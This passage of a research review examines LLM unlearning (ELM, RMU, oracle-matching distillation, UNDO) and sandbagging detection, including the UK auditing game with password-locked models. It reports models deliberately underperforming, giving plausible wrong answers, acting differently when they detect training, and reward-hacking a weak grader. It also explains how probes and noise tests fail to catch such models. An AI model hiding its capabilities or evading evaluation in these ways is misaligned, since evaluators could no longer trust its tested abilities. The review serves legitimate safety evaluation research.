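The same study also offers some support for unlearning. Jang and colleagues tested eight methods with a range of rewordings, and only ELM showed a recovery on this scale. RMU held up, as did TAR, a method built to resist tampering, although TAR reduced the model's general ability somewhat. RMU resisted new prompts better than ELM even though its output was garbled and ELM's was smooth, so judging the two by how natural their ignorance looked would have favored the less resistant method.

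Resistance to prompts does not show that knowledge has been removed. Zhong and Raghunathan intervened on the internal activity of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, with no further training, and recovered 77% of the original model's performance in biology and 39% in cybersecurity. This also limits what Dingeto's test can establish. Recognition in an RMU version of Zephyr-7B had fallen from 91% to 46% on that test, but a low score does not guarantee that the knowledge is inaccessible.

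In their impact statement, Gandikota and colleagues warn that ELM "may create a false sense of security", because a model could keep harmful knowledge that their measurements miss, and they advise against relying on unlearning alone. Their measurements were more thorough than most, with multiple-choice questions, probes at every layer and automated attacks. An evaluator who repeated all of them on the ELM version of Zephyr-7B would still have misjudged what the model knew, because it appeared ignorant in both its answers and its internal activations.

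## Oracle matching: a perfect copy of an ignorant model that is not ignorant

An irrelevant change to the prompt exposed the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, so its imitation of ignorance was far from complete. A defender of unlearning could reply that a better imitation would leave nothing to expose, and that a model which behaves exactly like an ignorant one is ignorant. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests this idea. Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues built a small model that had never learned a subject, then trained a second model, which had learned it, to give the same outputs as the first. The outputs matched almost exactly, but when the researchers retrained both models on the subject, the second still learned it much faster.

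### The four models

An oracle, in this research, is a model trained on the same data as another model, minus everything about the unwanted subject. Yoon and colleagues treat the oracle as the right standard for unlearning, and they accept that if the unwanted data also helped with something useful, a properly unlearned model should lose that too. Nobody has the oracle for a large commercial model, because building it would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues got around this by training all the models themselves at a small scale.

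Each experiment uses four models. The reference model learns from both wanted and unwanted data, and the oracle learns only from wanted data. The matched reference starts as the reference model and then trains to reproduce the oracle's outputs. The fresh student trains on the same outputs but starts from random weights.

In the language experiment, the models have 100 million parameters, and English is the wanted skill and Korean the unwanted one. The reference was trained on about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on only the English. In the arithmetic experiment, the models have 300 million parameters and are trained on about 100 million tokens of ordinary English mixed with generated arithmetic problems, some written as equations and some as short stories about marbles or cookies. The reference's training data included all four operations, while the oracle's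 included only addition and subtraction, with more English in place of multiplication and division.

To match the outputs, Lee and colleagues minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions. After a text s, it is the sum over all possible next tokens x of

P_oracle(x | s) · log [P_oracle(x | s) / P_student(x | s)].

The divergence is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the oracle does. The training text included the unwanted material, so the matched reference learned to react to Korean the way a model that reads only English would. In both experiments the divergence approached zero, and Lee and colleagues call the agreement effectively perfect. This standard is stricter than any multiple-choice benchmark, which compares a handful of answers, because the whole probability distribution had to match, including the probabilities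 of tokens the model would almost never write.

### What came back

Lee and colleagues then trained the matched reference, the fresh student and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates. They measured performance every five steps and, at each measurement, kept the result from the learning rate that worked best for an attacker. The attack used about 8 million tokens in the language experiment, less than 1% of the Korean in the reference's original training data, and about 2 million in the arithmetic experiment.

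| Model | Starting point | Outputs before the attack | Return of the unwanted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reference | Had learned the skill | Nearly identical to the oracle's | Fast |
| Fresh student | Random weights | Nearly identical to the oracle's | Slow, close to the oracle's pace |
| Oracle | Never learned the skill | (the standard) | Slow |

The order was the same in both experiments and at every learning rate. With this much training, even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% on multiplication and division. An evaluator therefore could not tell from the matched reference's score alone how much came from old knowledge and how much from new learning. The oracle provides a comparison because it received exactly the same training during the attack.

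The fresh student had also processed Korean text while learning to copy the oracle, so merely seeing Korean does not produce fast relearning. The difference must come from what the reference had learned beforehand.

The matched reference might have kept its Korean, or only a foundation for relearning it, such as internal features for the script and common word endings. Lee and colleagues' test does not separate the two, because they retrained on the skill they then measured. Deeb and Roger separate them better by retraining on some facts and testing on unrelated ones. The difference probably matters little to a safety evaluator, because in either case an attacker could regain the skill with much less training than it originally took to learn.

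### How the same outputs can sit on different weights

A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism. For an input x, it outputs a · b · x, and the task is to output 5x. Suppose one network learned the task, with a = 1 and b = 5, and unlearning then set a to 0. A second network never learned the task and has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both now output 0 for every input, so you can't tell them apart by comparing their outputs.

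Now train both on a single example, x = 1 with the right answer 5. Gradient descent on the usual squared error changes a by

learning rate × (5 − output) × b.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the first network's a rises to 0.25 and its output to 1.25, a quarter of the way to the right answer in one step. The second network's a rises to 0.005 and its output to 0.0005, one ten-thousandth of the way. The first network moves further because it still had the 5 in b, although its outputs could not reveal it before this step.

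The same holds for any test that looks only at outputs. Its result depends only on the answers a model gives, so two models that give the same answers get the same result. Better questions, more careful scoring, or reading the exact probabilities behind each answer cannot help.

Real models only come close to a perfect match. The matched reference agreed with the oracle almost perfectly on average, on text like its training data. A prompt very unlike that data might still have brought out a little Korean. Lee and colleagues did not look for one, because relearning was their only way of drawing out hidden abilities. Their experiment strongly supports the weak thesis, that passing behavioural tests cannot establish removal, but it leaves the strong thesis open.

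*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows when agreement between two models' outputs forces their internal representations to be similar. If the models give exactly equal probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the dimensions available, then the hidden state just before the output must be the same in both, up to an invertible linear transformation. The earlier layers can still differ. If the outputs are merely close, as measured by KL divergence, even the last hidden state can be very different.

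This happens because KL divergence nearly ignores rare events. Suppose the oracle gives some token a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion. This adds only about six millionths to the divergence, yet the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9, a large gap on the scale on which a network computes its scores. Nielsen and colleagues do prove a guarantee for models that never give any token a probability below some floor τ:

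(distance between scores)² ≤ (4 · (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

The models in the oracle experiment use the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, so τ can be at most 1/256,000 and the factor in front is at least 159 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.001, which would look like excellent agreement on a training curve, the upper bound on the squared distance is at least 159,000, which is too loose to guarantee anything in practice.

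### Unlearned models compared with an oracle

The controlled experiment used purpose-built models, but one can ask the same question about ordinary unlearned models wherever an oracle exists. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did so for 398 publicly released models made with eight unlearning methods. The models had learned facts about fictitious authors and then undergone unlearning that targeted some of those authors. The oracle was a model trained without the targeted authors. Song and colleagues asked questions that pointed to a targeted author and kept the cases where the model did not give the name. They then translated the model's middle-layer activity into words and checked whether the name was among the top ten.

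In 85% of the unlearned models, the name turned up more often than in the oracle. On a scale where 0 is the oracle and 1 is the original model, the median was 0.69, so the typical unlearned model had moved less than a third of the way to the oracle. Models that behaved similarly had widely different scores. Models unlearned with NPO had a median of 0, so some unlearning does bring a model's internals close to the oracle's by this measure.

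The measure predicted how models would respond to retraining. Models with more hidden access needed fewer steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered somewhat more (0.35). Among the models that had passed the behavioural test, the correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18, and the measure could not predict which individual facts would return. Unlearning may disable a shared route to all the facts, so that retraining on a few reopens it for the rest. Song and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits the toy network, where one weight had switched everything off.

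They also trained a model to do well on the internal measure. As they increased the training pressure, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten facts that came back under retraining rose from 28% to 39%. Training had hidden the knowledge from that measure. This is a concern for any plan to replace output tests with an internal test, because a developer can spoil the internal test in much the same way by training against it.

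### Starting again from fresh weights

The fresh student in the oracle experiment behaved and relearned like the oracle. This suggests that ordinary unlearning could be fixed by training a new model, with random weights, to copy the unlearned one. Training one model (the student) to copy the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In principle the student learns only what the teacher's outputs show, so it should not pick up knowledge that the teacher still has but doesn't reveal.

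Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the unwanted text and lowers it on the wanted text. Maximum entropy pushes the model's predictions on unwanted text toward a blind guess over the whole vocabulary. RMU, also a comparison method in the ELM study, scrambles the model's internal activity. All three could suppress the unwanted skill. Maximum entropy raised the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss of about 12.45 for a blind guess over 256,000 tokens, while English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Gradient difference raised the Korean loss to 35.1, far worse than guessing.

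Still, these models relearned quickly. Their distilled students relearned much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. Results were weaker for RMU in arithmetic, but the student still resisted relearning markedly better than its teacher. A teacher that still shows some of the skill will probably pass some of it on, and the RMU teacher solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems, compared with 1.3% for the maximum entropy teacher. It had also dropped to 62% on the wanted problems, compared with 80% for maximum entropy.

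A teacher can also pass on a skill that it never shows. In a side experiment on children's stories, Lee's group used unlearning to suppress a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled that model into a small student. The student quickly relearned to write about trees. It had presumably learned something about them from the probabilities assigned to words the teacher didn't choose. This weakens any claim that distillation automatically removes knowledge.

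In a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee explains why this usually works by borrowing an idea from research on subliminal learning. In those experiments, a teacher with a quirk, such as an obsession with cats, writes plain sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers acquires the quirk. Early results suggested that this happens only when teacher and student start from the same initial weights. If so, a student with fresh weights would not pick up whatever the teacher conceals. Lee extends the idea to a teacher that only pretends to be well behaved, and expects a fresh student trained on it to actually be well behaved.

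Later work has made this explanation doubtful. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits pass between models that differ in initial weights, order of training data, and even size, with transfer in both directions between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from low-rank adapters, the small add-on matrices that ELM also uses, and reports that it disappears when training adjusts all the weights. If the first finding is right, starting from fresh weights does not reliably block hidden traits. Training adjusted all the weights in Lee's students, so there may have been little to block if the second finding is right.

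Neither result casts doubt on the relearning experiments, which also have some independent support. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Meta, 2026) reports that a distilled student kept 78% of its teacher's advantage in generalisation but only 2% of what the teacher had memorised. Memorised passages are not the same as a skill in virology, but distillation does seem to leave behind a good deal of what the teacher learned. There is no settled account of why, so it is hard to predict when distillation will fail to do this.

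### UNDO: damage, then repair

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training a model from scratch. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is an attempt by Lee and colleagues to get part of the benefit for part of the price. The first step is ordinary unlearning. The second damages the resulting weights θ_suppressed with random noise N:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N.

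The third step repairs the damage by distillation, with the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. Training stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skill or has gone through the pretraining data once.

α sets how much of the old model the student keeps. At α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.30 (both invented) give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight, since the noise adds only 0.018. This is consistent with the experiments, where β had little effect for most values of α and shrinking the weights without noise also worked.

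More damage made the model harder to retrain but increased the compute needed to repair it. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. Closing half the gap between plain unlearning and that standard took around 30%. Two methods designed to resist relearning did worse under the longer attack. One seeks flat regions of the loss, and the other adds noise to the model's internal activity.

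UNDO's bigger saving is in labelling. To filter a training set, a developer must label every document as dangerous or safe. UNDO needs such labels only for the unlearning step, which used about 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation can run on unlabelled text. If a company already plans to distil its model, unlearning first adds little work. Otherwise, 60% of a pretraining run is a very large amount of compute to spend on removing one subject.

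The results on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, are more modest. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an existing 2-billion-parameter model, and set α to 0.25 and β to zero, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. UNDO made the models harder to retrain in both biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of relearning attack, whether it followed maximum entropy or RMU. But accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by nearly five points on average, and some competing methods balanced safety and general ability about as well.

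Lee and colleagues blame a shortage of training. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Gemma-2-2B had originally read, while the small models at α = 0.6 had needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining data to recover. With heavier damage, Gemma did not recover:

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last figure is what blind guessing would give, so the setting that worked well on the small models destroyed the larger one, at least with this little repair. Light damage may not be enough either, since the benefit in the arithmetic experiment became meaningful only from about α = 0.55. A developer with the original data and more compute could plausibly do much better, as Lee and colleagues expect, but the strong claims for UNDO are based on the two small experiments.

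### How far the result carries

The oracle experiment bears on two claims. The weaker claim is that identical behaviour does not imply identical knowledge. A single clear example is enough to show this, so the small size of the models hardly matters. The stronger claim is that training a model's outputs generally leaves its knowledge in place, and how well the experiment supports this depends heavily on its details.

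The models were weak as well as small. A loss of 4.94 on English is equivalent to choosing each next token at random from about 140 equally likely ones. Half of the reference model's training data was in the unwanted language, whereas dangerous biology is a tiny fraction of a real training set. A skill that took up half of pretraining has probably shaped more of the network, which could make it harder to remove. On the other hand, Korean and English are easy to tell apart, while dangerous biology overlaps with harmless biology, so a large model has more related knowledge from which to rebuild what it lost. It isn't obvious whether these differences make removal easier or harder overall in a real model. The evidence on larger models so far agrees with the small experiment. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found, on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, that the methods that look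 best before retraining are the ones where the most removed knowledge returns after it.

The assumed attacker is strong. They have full access to the weights and a supply of good training text, and are willing to try ten learning rates. Such an attacker is realistic for a model whose weights anyone can download, though not for a chatbot behind a company's own service. This is the right standard for an inability argument. Lee makes the same distinction in the *Bitter Lessons* essay, arguing that suppression that takes little compute may be enough when a developer only needs a model that behaves as if it never learned something, but not against a determined adversary.

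Lee's essay goes much further than the paper. Lee argues that training compresses a network's abilities into one structure that supports many behaviours at once, so removing an ability means rebuilding a good part of that structure. Lee concludes that robust unlearning after training may not be practical, and says existing methods "don't work, and I suspect that no method will". Developers can succeed, in Lee's view, by never training the model on the material or by damaging the model enough to destroy the relevant structure. Lee considers this damage necessary but not sufficient, so a developer would still have to test whether the ability comes back.

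This seems too pessimistic. Some of the models that Song and colleagues examined had gone through plain gradient difference or RMU, without distillation. At the right settings, only 2.5% and 0% of the forgotten facts, respectively, came back under retraining, but at other settings 80% and 70% did. These were facts about invented authors, which a model learns late in training, and they are likely easier to remove than a subject it met throughout. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that lowered accuracy after relearning on both the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, while preserving MMLU. This reduces what comes back but doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Still, it suggests that low-compute unlearning can improve, and that an evaluator cannot infer from a method's name whether the knowledge is still there.

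### Whether it applies to ELM

Lee and colleagues did not test ELM, so any conclusion about it is an inference. Oracle matching trains a model to copy the outputs of a model that never learned the subject, and those outputs contain none of the unwanted knowledge. ELM has no such model to copy and instead uses the original model's own imitation of a novice as its target.

This appears to weaken the case that ELM removes the skill. If training a model to match a truly ignorant one almost perfectly can leave the skill in the weights, training it to roughly match an imagined ignorant one should be able to as well. ELM also changes the model much less. The matched reference could adjust all of its weights throughout a full course of training and still kept enough to relearn quickly, whereas ELM freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to a few early layers. One would therefore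 expect the lost biology score to be recoverable, and Jang and colleagues recovered most of it.

On the other side, ELM might damage the knowledge itself more than oracle matching does. Oracle matching trains a model only to look ignorant, and once its outputs match the ignorant model's, there is no pressure to change anything else. ELM's target goes beyond ignorance, since its extreme exponent gives the right answer even less probability than a novice would. Gradient difference is evidence against this argument, because it drove the loss on Korean far above that of a blind guess and the model still relearned quickly.

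Distillation could in principle repair ELM too, with the ELM model as the teacher and a fresh model as the student. ELM's fluent text might make it a better teacher than a model that produces gibberish. But some prompts still elicit the suppressed knowledge, and if similar text appeared in the distillation data, the student could learn that knowledge from the teacher.

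## The UK auditing game: can testers spot a model that imitates a weaker one?

In the experiments on ELM and oracle matching, the researchers always knew which model had learned the subject, whereas a real evaluator has to judge an unfamiliar model in limited time. Taylor and colleagues recreated that situation in 2025 as a game between two teams of researchers. Most of the researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the rest from the research organisation FAR.AI. The red team built five models, two of which hid part of their ability, and the blue team had to work out which models were hiding ability. In its first attempt, the blue team judged one of the five correctly, and the only model it was willing to release was one of the two hiding ability.

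### A lock with a known key

To score a game like this, someone has to know which models are imitating weaker ones, and a low test score alone doesn't show that. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a weak model's answers when it doesn't. Anyone with the password can therefore check for hidden ability by running the same test with and without it. If the score is much higher with the password, the model had the ability even when it scored low.

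This reasoning fails if the password itself helps with the task, so Taylor and colleagues ruled out passwords that contained any relevant information. They also required each sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test, and the difference had to be repeatable and statistically significant. The blue team never saw the passwords.

The benign models could score at most 5 points below the models the red team had made them from. Taylor and colleagues explain that they needed this rule because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability. A benign model that got worse might instead have learned to underperform under some condition that nobody had thought to check. After training, two benign models scored about ten points lower on a set of hacking exercises, and the red team dropped those pairings from the game because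 it could not rule out hidden underperformance.

### Five models and 240 hours

The blue team received all five models' weights and test results, but no information about how the red team had made the models. For comparison, it also had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be benign. The tests were a set of reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), a coding test (BigCodeBench), difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), the hacking exercises (Intercode CTF) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In phase two, it had 80 more and could also train the models.

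To win, the testers had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model. They also needed evidence that a referee found clear enough. The table shows the probabilities they assigned.

| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests, imitating Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on the hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
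| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes changes language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified only Oak correctly in phase one, and only Cedar and Maple in phase two. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. The testers' stated probabilities likely overstate how sure they were, because the rules rewarded extreme answers, but their phase-one report said they were confident that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

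The mistake about Yew matters most for unlearning. Yew was the benign comparison model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The testers had the original model for comparison and still gave Yew a 95% probability of sandbagging. They expected more from a model of that apparent size, so they found ordinary weaknesses suspicious, such as repeating a command that had already failed. An evaluator who expects an unlearned model to be hiding something could likewise mistake real ignorance for sandbagging.

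### Why a borrowed weakness is hard to see

The red team had learned from a practice round that made-up mistakes were easier to catch than weaker models' real ones. One sandbagger in that round, Tarun, was trained on answers from a model instructed to make plausible mistakes. Its code contained errors that looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two, or returning a table without its last row. The blue team reached 91% on Tarun in only 40 hours. The other sandbagger, Beren, was trained on real mistakes by weaker models, and the blue team got no higher than 49% on it.

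For the final game, both sandbaggers imitated a real weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar imitated Llama's full set of probabilities for each next word, much as the matched reference copied its oracle. One puzzle lists some furniture and instruments, including five trombones, and asks for the number of instruments. With its password, Cedar correctly answers 11. Without it, Cedar writes a numbered list that includes the chairs, notes that they are not instruments, and answers 8. The weaker model writes a similar list and answers 6. Cedar had never trained on these puzzles, so it had learned a way of making mistakes that carried over to new tasks.

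| Test | Cedar | Cedar with password | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 75% | 90% | 61% |
| Coding | 44% | 48% | 39% |
| Hacking exercises | 31% | 58% | 21% |
| Science questions | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 97% |

On four of the five tests, Cedar without its password scored between the weaker model and its own full ability. The exception was tic-tac-toe, which the weaker model plays almost perfectly, so Cedar's losses there were not a faithful imitation. This might have exposed Cedar, but Maple, a benign model far larger than Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 5% on the game.

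The forensic test that Cacioli borrowed from psychologists flags scores below chance, so it would not have caught Cedar either. Cedar scored 37% on the science questions, where guessing among the four options would score 25% on average.

Reading transcripts mostly produced false alarms. An AI agent that read them for the testers noted that Baobab scored almost exactly 50% on the science questions and suggested that the model might have aimed for a score that looked neither weak nor strong. Changing the prompt worked no better. The testers tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. Cedar gained less from these than the benign comparison model. Different benign models also responded to different prompts, so the testers could not determine how much improvement was normal.

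The best evidence in phase one came from deception probes, simple decoders that the testers trained to distinguish a model's internal activity when it plays an honest character from when it plays a dishonest one. The probes gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tests, and later analysis confirmed that the scores fell when Cedar had its password. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had trained into Baobab and Oak to trigger them, and they did not work on Oak at all. The testers therefore didn't trust the probes enough to use the result for Cedar, although it was correct.

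Deception probes would probably not help with unlearned models. Cedar had the right answer available but gave a worse one, and the probes may have detected signs of that conflict. If unlearning stops the answer from forming, as it seems to in the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, there may be no conflict to detect.

### One correct answer brings the ability back

In phase two, the testers trained four of the five models on a stronger model's worked solution to one problem from the test, then ran the rest of the test again. They had no time to train Yew. Cedar improved on every test where it had been sandbagging, and always scored higher than it did with its password. The testers ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, where Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and Oak gained about 35 points.

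One solved problem cannot teach a model to solve dozens of different ones, so the model must already have had most of the ability. So little training is probably enough because a password-locked model has its full ability plus a learned condition for using it. Training on a correct answer without the password contradicts that condition. Removing the condition takes a much smaller change to the weights than learning the subject, so training tends to do that first. The two-weight toy network recovered quickly for a similar reason.

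This would also explain why training on the wrong task failed with Oak. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one of the reasoning puzzles, its score rose by 7 points on the puzzles but did not improve on the hacking exercises. Oak's condition applied only to tasks where the model uses software tools, so training on a puzzle did not contradict it. The testers had seen the same lack of improvement during the game and lowered their suspicion of Oak from 93% to 49%. Cedar's condition covered nearly everything, so training on a single science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points.

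Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore either sandbagger's hidden performance. Refusals dropped almost to zero, but test scores mostly fell. Refusals had not caused either model's low scores, so training against refusals did not address the cause.

### Why benign models improved too

The same training also raised some benign models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. Sandbagging had lowered Cedar's science score by only 8 points, so a benign model's gain could be as large as the drop caused by sandbagging.

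Part of the explanation is that few models do their best on a test without help. A demonstration can raise a model's score without adding any knowledge, by showing it how to lay out its reasoning or present its answer. Llama-3.1-8B gained the same 10 points on the puzzles when its one example came from the coding test, which suggests it had picked up a better way of working. In tic-tac-toe, however, the models learned the answer. The opponent always responds to the same moves in the same way, so a model can win by repeating the game in the demonstration, and most models rose to nearly 100%. The testers also kept whichever stage of training gave the biggest improvement, which would make every gain look somewhat larger.

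The size of an improvement is therefore a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. Oak scored 28% on the hacking exercises without its password and 41% with it, and would have reached about 63% after training. The original Llama-3.3-70B, from which the red team made Oak, scored 56%. Training evidently did more than unlock the ability that the password unlocked.

Removing underperformance is easier than proving it was there, because removal only requires that no model ends up below its ability, while proof also requires that no honest model is wrongly flagged. An inability argument requires only removal. If Baobab scores 55% on a dangerous subject before training and 65% after it, a careful evaluator should base the decision on 65%, whatever the reason for the difference. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that proof matters too, because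 a model that sandbags may also deceive in other ways. That is a good reason to worry about a model with a motive to underperform, but a much weaker one if the model merely went through poor unlearning.

Testers cannot always use training, because outside testers often lack the access it requires and nobody can write a perfect demonstration for a task such as open-ended research.

The noise test did worse in this setting than earlier work had suggested. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the sandbaggers' weights and recorded the best score at any noise level. That score averaged 9.4% above the starting score on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 3.8% above on tasks where they were not. With noise, models that had only been told to sandbag roughly doubled their scores. So noise can disrupt underperformance, but its effect on models trained to underperform was too small and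 inconsistent to identify them reliably.

### From password locks to unlearning

Taylor and colleagues warn that developers could instil sandbagging by mistake, either through shallow unlearning or through training that removes only a model's open refusals and leaves it quietly underperforming instead.

However, the game could not have included an unlearned model. A benign model was allowed to lose only 5 points, and ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score by about 35. The red team also could not have shown that an unlearned model was a sandbagger, because it has no password. The game's results therefore apply to unlearning only by partial analogy.

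| | Password-locked model | Model with suppressed knowledge | Strategic sandbagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the ability back without training | The password | Perhaps nothing, perhaps an unusual prompt | A belief that the test is over |
| How anyone knows the ability is there | Its makers have the password | Only by further investigation | Only by further investigation |
| Motive | None needed | None needed | Yes |
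| Reasoning to read | Often none | Often none | Probably some, if it has to plan |

An unlearned model is harder to test with prompts because it has no built-in trigger, so there may be no prompt that restores the lost ability. Sometimes one exists by accident. In the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, the irrelevant change to the prompt that restored most of the lost biology score worked much like a password.

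Dingeto's distinction between concealed and erased knowledge depends on whether any prompt can bring the knowledge back. The answer is certain for a password-locked model, but for an unlearned model it depends on how thoroughly testers have searched for such a prompt. A model classified as "erased" can therefore be reclassified as "concealing" when a tester finds one that works.

Dingeto also built a detector that compares the option a model seems to recognise internally with the one it gives. In a password-locked model from another group, it distinguished concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The detector needs a copy of the model from before the change. The blue team could not have used this method, because the rules barred them from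 working out which original models the red team had started with. But a developer that uses unlearning on its own model has the earlier version and could give it to an auditor.

*Compared to What?* builds suppressed models without a password by freezing all the layers below a certain point during unlearning, so whatever those layers held is known to remain. It compares these models with one that never learned the material. The two kinds could barely be told apart from their answers (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55), and paraphrasing the questions hardly helped (0.51 to 0.58). Examining the models' internals or retraining them gave AUROCs between 0.65 and 1.00. The same methods scored near 0.5 on other models that had never learned the material, so they were not just detecting random differences between training runs.

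This is close to what happened with Cedar, but these models were trained to forget rather than to sandbag. It is stronger evidence about unlearning than the game provides, though the lower end of that range is not much better than guessing.

### Training with weaker teachers

The blue team could give its models a correct solution to learn from, but evaluators may not have one as AI systems overtake the people who check their work. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues studied this problem in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, their red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time when the system prompt called for it. Their blue team then tried to restore the model's performance in olympiad mathematics, science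 and programming, using much weaker models and ten answers it knew to be correct.

One approach was to train the sandbagger to copy a weaker model's answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the teacher, this recovered 85% to 94% of the lost performance, but with the still weaker Llama-3.1-8B it recovered only 40% in mathematics. The other approach was reinforcement learning, in which the weaker model graded the sandbagger's answers and training rewarded high grades. On its own this almost always failed, because the sandbagger learned to write wrong answers that the grader scored highly. Using only the ten verified answers for grading also failed, because the sandbagger hardly ever gave a correct answer and so there was almost nothing to reward.

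Training the model to copy a teacher's answers before applying reinforcement learning worked much better. Even with Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, the combination recovered 88% of full performance in mathematics and 99% in science. Copying presumably broke the model's habit of giving wrong answers, so that it then gave enough correct ones for reinforcement learning to reward.

Those figures fell to 36% and 60% when the researchers gave the model cues for telling training from deployment. The model could then answer correctly during training, leaving little to correct, and return to wrong answers afterwards. In some runs, the copying stage reduced the sandbagging and reinforcement learning partly brought it back.

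The simplest version of this failure doesn't require a strategy, although it looks like one. It happens when a behaviour depends on some feature of the prompt and training uses only prompts without that feature. Oak met both conditions, and it kept underperforming on the hacking exercises after training on puzzles, even though it had no plan to resist training. If a model's password happened to be a phrase that appears only in training prompts, the model would perform well throughout training and badly afterwards, again without any plan to do so.

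An unlearned model is less likely to behave this way by accident, because the usual unlearning objectives don't reward it for distinguishing training from deployment. A milder version is more plausible, in which retraining in one format restores the knowledge only in that format. An evaluator can guard against this by testing the retrained model in several formats, including the one users will see. A strategic model would be harder to test because it could find new cues on its own, and the evaluator would have to remove cues without knowing which ones the model was using.

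### How well the stand-ins represent real sandbagging

Dyer and colleagues went further than the game and tried to detect strategic sandbagging from scores alone. Their test compares how probable a series of scores is if the agent is sandbagging optimally with how probable it is if the agent is incompetent and always takes the safest action.

In the simulation, the most dangerous action scores 90 points 75% of the time, and the safest action does so 1% of the time. If a sandbagger would begin with the most dangerous action, a first score of 90 favours sandbagging over incompetence by 75 to 1. If it would begin with the safest action, both explanations predict the same scores, so the ratio is 1 whatever the score.

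When the agent could score up to 500 points in 50 rounds before the evaluators shut it down, it could take some dangerous actions without exceeding the limit, and the test identified it almost perfectly. With a limit of 100 points, the test was nearly useless even if the agent expected only 100 unsupervised rounds after release. Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping an agent from learning how strict the limit is.

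The test is of little use against a model like Cedar. It depends on the evaluator knowing what incompetence looks like, and Cedar was trained to imitate incompetence. The test doesn't suit an unlearned model either, because such a model isn't considering any limit or planning for anything.

In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom say the game's sandbaggers may be unrealistically hard to detect and also unrealistically easy to unlock. They may be too hard to detect because training gave them a fixed policy, so they never had to reason about when to underperform. A real sandbagger would probably have to, and might do so where a monitor could read its reasoning. They may be too easy to unlock because a model with its own goals might resist. I think the first concern matters less for unlearning than for strategic sandbagging, because an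 unlearned model doesn't have to reason about underperforming either.

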